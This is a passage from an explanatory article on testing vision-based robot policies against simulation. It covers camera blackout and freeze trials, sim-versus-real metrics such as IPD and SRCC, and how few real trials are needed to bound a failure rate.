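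They also ran ten trials per condition on a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl. π0.5 succeeded in all ten with normal images, nine with the scene camera's image blacked out, five with it frozen, and none with the wrist camera's image either blacked out or frozen. The conditions ranked in the same order as in simulation, but blacking out the scene camera's image did far less harm than it did there.

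Hiding things from one camera could also show whether a policy relies on a goal marker or a shadow.

### Real images without a moving robot

In the fourth test, a person steers the robot through the task while a computer records the real camera's images and the joint readings. Engineers build a matching simulated scene, move the simulated arm through the same joint positions and render every frame. The policy then receives each real image and its simulated counterpart, with identical joint readings, and a program compares the resulting actions. The test is safe because the policy's outputs are never sent to the robot.

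A difference between two actions is hard to interpret without a scale. *Blackout vs. Freeze* uses a suitable one in another experiment, which measures how much the action changes when the target in the image moves by 3 cm. If switching from simulated to real images changes the action as much, a gripper with 1 cm to spare may miss. The replica will never match the real scene exactly, so engineers should also shift the simulated objects by a few millimetres to see how much of the difference comes from misalignment.

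The recording shows only situations that the person steering the robot reached, and the policy's own mistakes may lead to others. Early frames can also be misleading. With a frozen wrist camera, the policies' movement commands pointed in almost the same direction as normal during the first second (median cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction). The similarity was about zero between about 2.5 and 4 seconds, so a test on the first second alone would have found almost nothing wrong.

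### Measuring the gap between two cameras

Chen and Negrut (2024), in *Instance Performance Difference*, propose a metric for the gap between a simulated and a real camera. They match each object in a real photograph with its simulated counterpart and run the same detector on both images. For each object, they calculate how well the predicted box overlaps the true one, from 0 to 1. The metric is

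IPD = average of |overlap in the real image − overlap in the simulated image|.

A good simulated camera should make the detector fail on the same objects in a render as in a photograph. Suppose the overlaps for two rocks are 0.9 and 0.1 in the photograph but 0.1 and 0.9 in the render. The average overlap is 0.5 in both images, so comparing averages would show no gap, but the IPD is 0.8.

Chen and Negrut compared two ways of shading simulated lunar rocks. With a detector trained on real photographs, the first method had an IPD of 0.23 and the second had 0.32, so the first was closer to reality. But the IPD depends on the detector, and the first method's rose to 0.38 with a detector trained on that method's renders.

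*A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022), an earlier paper from the same group, compares the statistical distribution of a vision algorithm's performance on real and simulated images, without requiring an exact replica of each scene. Both methods evaluate a vision algorithm, which may use different image details than the robot's policy does. The fourth test adapts the idea to the policy by measuring its action instead of the detector's overlap.

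### Why similar images are weak evidence

Image-similarity scores measure how much two sets of images differ, but not whether the difference affects the policy. For a small change in an image, the change in the action is roughly

Σ gᵢ Δxᵢ,

where Δxᵢ is the change at pixel i and gᵢ is how strongly the action responds to that pixel. A similarity score contains nothing about g.

If every pixel in a 128 by 128 depth or grey image is wrong by 5 brightness levels out of 255, the mean squared error is 25. It is also about 25 if the only error is that a fork covering 41 pixels has vanished, changing each of those pixels by 100 levels. PSNR, a common similarity score calculated from the mean squared error, is therefore about 34 decibels in both cases. A policy could easily ignore the first error, but the second would prevent it from detecting the fork and picking it up.

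More elaborate scores can also be misleading. Examples are the Fréchet Inception Distance for Zhou and colleagues' grasping policies and a depth benchmark for Liu and colleagues' cleaning models.

Feature plots have a similar weakness. They reduce the thousands of values inside a network to one point per image, usually with real and simulated images in different colours. If the two groups overlap, a small difference that the plot leaves out may still determine the action. If they are separate, the policy may still work well; Wei and colleagues' best policies, for example, could tell simulated images from real ones.

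### Why saliency maps don't settle it either

Attention maps, which show how much weight a network gives to each image patch, are often used as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to influence the network most. In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) replayed the same robot movement in reality and in simulation, compared π0's attention on about 280 frames, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.85. They conclude that the simulated images alone are not enough to change the policy's predictions drastically.

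That conclusion goes further than the measurement, which compared attention and not actions. A score of 0.85 is also less impressive than it sounds, because attention is never negative and so even unrelated maps have some similarity. Two large maps filled with independent random values between 0 and 1 would score about 0.75. Comparing maps from unrelated scenes would give the right baseline for real attention maps, which could be higher or lower.

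A saliency map shows which part of an image influences a policy, but not which property of that part the policy relies on. The map could show a bright spot on a cup whether the policy recognizes the cup by its shape or relies on its flawless simulated depth readings.

*Blackout vs. Freeze* found that the amount of attention a policy gives each camera explains little of what it does with the images. Policies trained with black images gave more attention to the working camera. But imposing a similar division of attention on a policy without this training raised its success with a black scene camera only from 22.0% to 26.7%, compared with the 94.7% achieved by training.

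### Does the simulator rank policies correctly?

The fifth test runs the same episodes in a replica and in the real place. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory room with three arrangements of obstacles and tested nine navigation policies on a wheeled robot. They made 810 runs, half of them real. To summarize the results, they defined the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient, or SRCC. If policy i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies, then

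SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²).

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. A value near 1 means policies with higher simulated scores also have higher real scores, and a value near 0 means simulated scores do not predict real ones.

With the settings of a 2019 navigation competition, the SRCC for success was only 0.18, although nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation. SRCC depends on the differences between policies, and when every policy scores close to 100%, few differences remain and chance can account for many of them. For example, a policy with a true success rate of 95% has a standard error of about 3 points over 45 episodes. The real success rates varied widely, but the simulated scores were too close together to reflect this.

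Conversely, three policies that score 20%, 30% and 40% in simulation and 60%, 70% and 80% in reality have an SRCC of 1, even though every simulated score is 40 percentage points too low.

A low SRCC may have a cause other than the camera images. Kadian and colleagues found that their policies had learned to slide along walls, which the simulator allowed but the real robot's safety stop prevented. Turning off sliding in the simulator raised the SRCC from 0.18 to 0.84. They chose this setting because it gave the best correlation on the same data, so the true improvement may be smaller.

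The same problem occurs with robot arms. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) compared five models in a simulator and on a real two-armed robot. Repairing the simulated contacts raised the rank correlation between simulator and robot from 0.40 to 0.97. The ranking on the real robot was uncertain, because the third and fourth models differed by only one success in 30 trials.

Matched episodes may also differ in more than the images. When Sadek and colleagues tested navigation in a scanned building, the simulator gave their map-based robot a perfect map of the areas it had viewed, while in the real building the robot had to build the map from its sensor readings.

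### How well do the newest simulators predict real success?

Recent simulators often rank policies correctly but can be far off on their success rates. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested four policies trained only on simulated demonstrations for a low-cost arm, plus a fifth system that combined one of them with a language model that writes code. All five ran on the same 45 layouts in simulation and on the real arm. The two rankings were identical, but simulated success was 9 to 31 percentage points too high. Hickok attributes much of the gap on one group of tasks to a real plastic bin that was lighter than the simulated one and moved too easily, so again the images weren't the main suspected cause.

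*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), *DREAM* (2026) and *SimFoundry* (2026) tested policies in simulations reconstructed from real scenes, while *X2Real* (2026) used a scene matched to the real one by hand.

| Source | Agreement between simulation and reality | Error in the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hickok | Same order for five policies | 9–31 points too high |
| *YUBI-Real2Sim* | Better of two policies correct in 8 of 9 comparisons | 31 points on average |
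| *DREAM* | Comparisons between policies preserved | Mostly 7–14 points too low |
| *SimFoundry*, stacking dishes | Correlation of 0.88 over three policies | One policy: 34% simulated, 100% real |
| *X2Real* | Correlation of 0.74 over tasks, for one policy | One task: 0% simulated, 70% real |

Success in simulation is therefore not even a reliable upper limit on success in the real world. In another *X2Real* task, the policy did well in both simulation and the real world but in different ways, which success rates alone would not show.

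*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) looks separately at changes in blur, contrast and lighting. It compares how five policies rank under these changes in three simulators with how they rank on a real arm. The rank correlations were 0, 0.6 and 0.7. With only five policies, 14 of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of at least 0.7, so a random order would reach that level about 12% of the time.

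There may be too few real trials to rank policies. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) identified the better of two policies with confidence on only two of five tasks.

A newer kind of simulator replaces the renderer with a network that generates video. *RoboWorld* (2026) used one to test eight policies, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between those test results and real-world results. Such a network avoids the regularities of a conventional renderer but may introduce its own.

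*When the World Is the Test Suite* also describes SureSim, which combines many simulated trials with a few real ones that have simulated counterparts. This helps only if the simulated outcome of an episode predicts its real outcome. In the ideal case, with unlimited simulated trials, n real trials become worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

trials, where ρ is the correlation between paired outcomes. Hickok's counts give a ρ of about 0.46 over all 225 pairs, so 30 real trials would be worth about 38. The correlation between the five policies' overall success rates was much higher, at 0.90, but that is no help in predicting single episodes.

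### What can thirty real trials establish?

If a policy's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 30 failures in 30 trials, the upper limit for p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%.

Thirty failures in 30 trials are enough to reject a policy, since even a success rate of 9.5%, the 95% upper confidence bound, would be too low for most purposes. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound.

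Thirty successes are much less conclusive. By the same calculation, the failure rate could still be 9.5%, or about one attempt in ten. Lower limits take far more trials:

| Trials without a single failure | The failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Kadian and colleagues needed six minutes per run, and at that rate 2,995 trials would take about 300 hours. A single failure would raise the required number to over 4,700. A simulator can easily run that many trials, but the resulting limit on the failure rate applies only in simulation. One of Hickok's policies, for example, put a single object in the bin in nine of nine simulated episodes but three of nine real ones.

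If a robot working near people makes 200 attempts a day, a failure rate of 9.5% would mean 19 failures a day. Most might be harmless, but successful attempts can also be dangerous. In two of the nine successful WidowX trials with a black scene camera, the robot touched something it shouldn't have. *Blackout vs. Freeze* notes that OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, recognizes unintended contact and the release of objects as robot hazards in its guidance. Testers should count contacts and drops separately from failures. Even if neither occurs in ten trials, the true rate could still be one in four attempts.

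These limits also hold only for conditions like those in the trials. If no trial included a glass door or a hand in front of the camera, the results provide no limit for those situations. A robot near people therefore needs caps on speed and force, and a way to stop, that work even when the policy's images are wrong.
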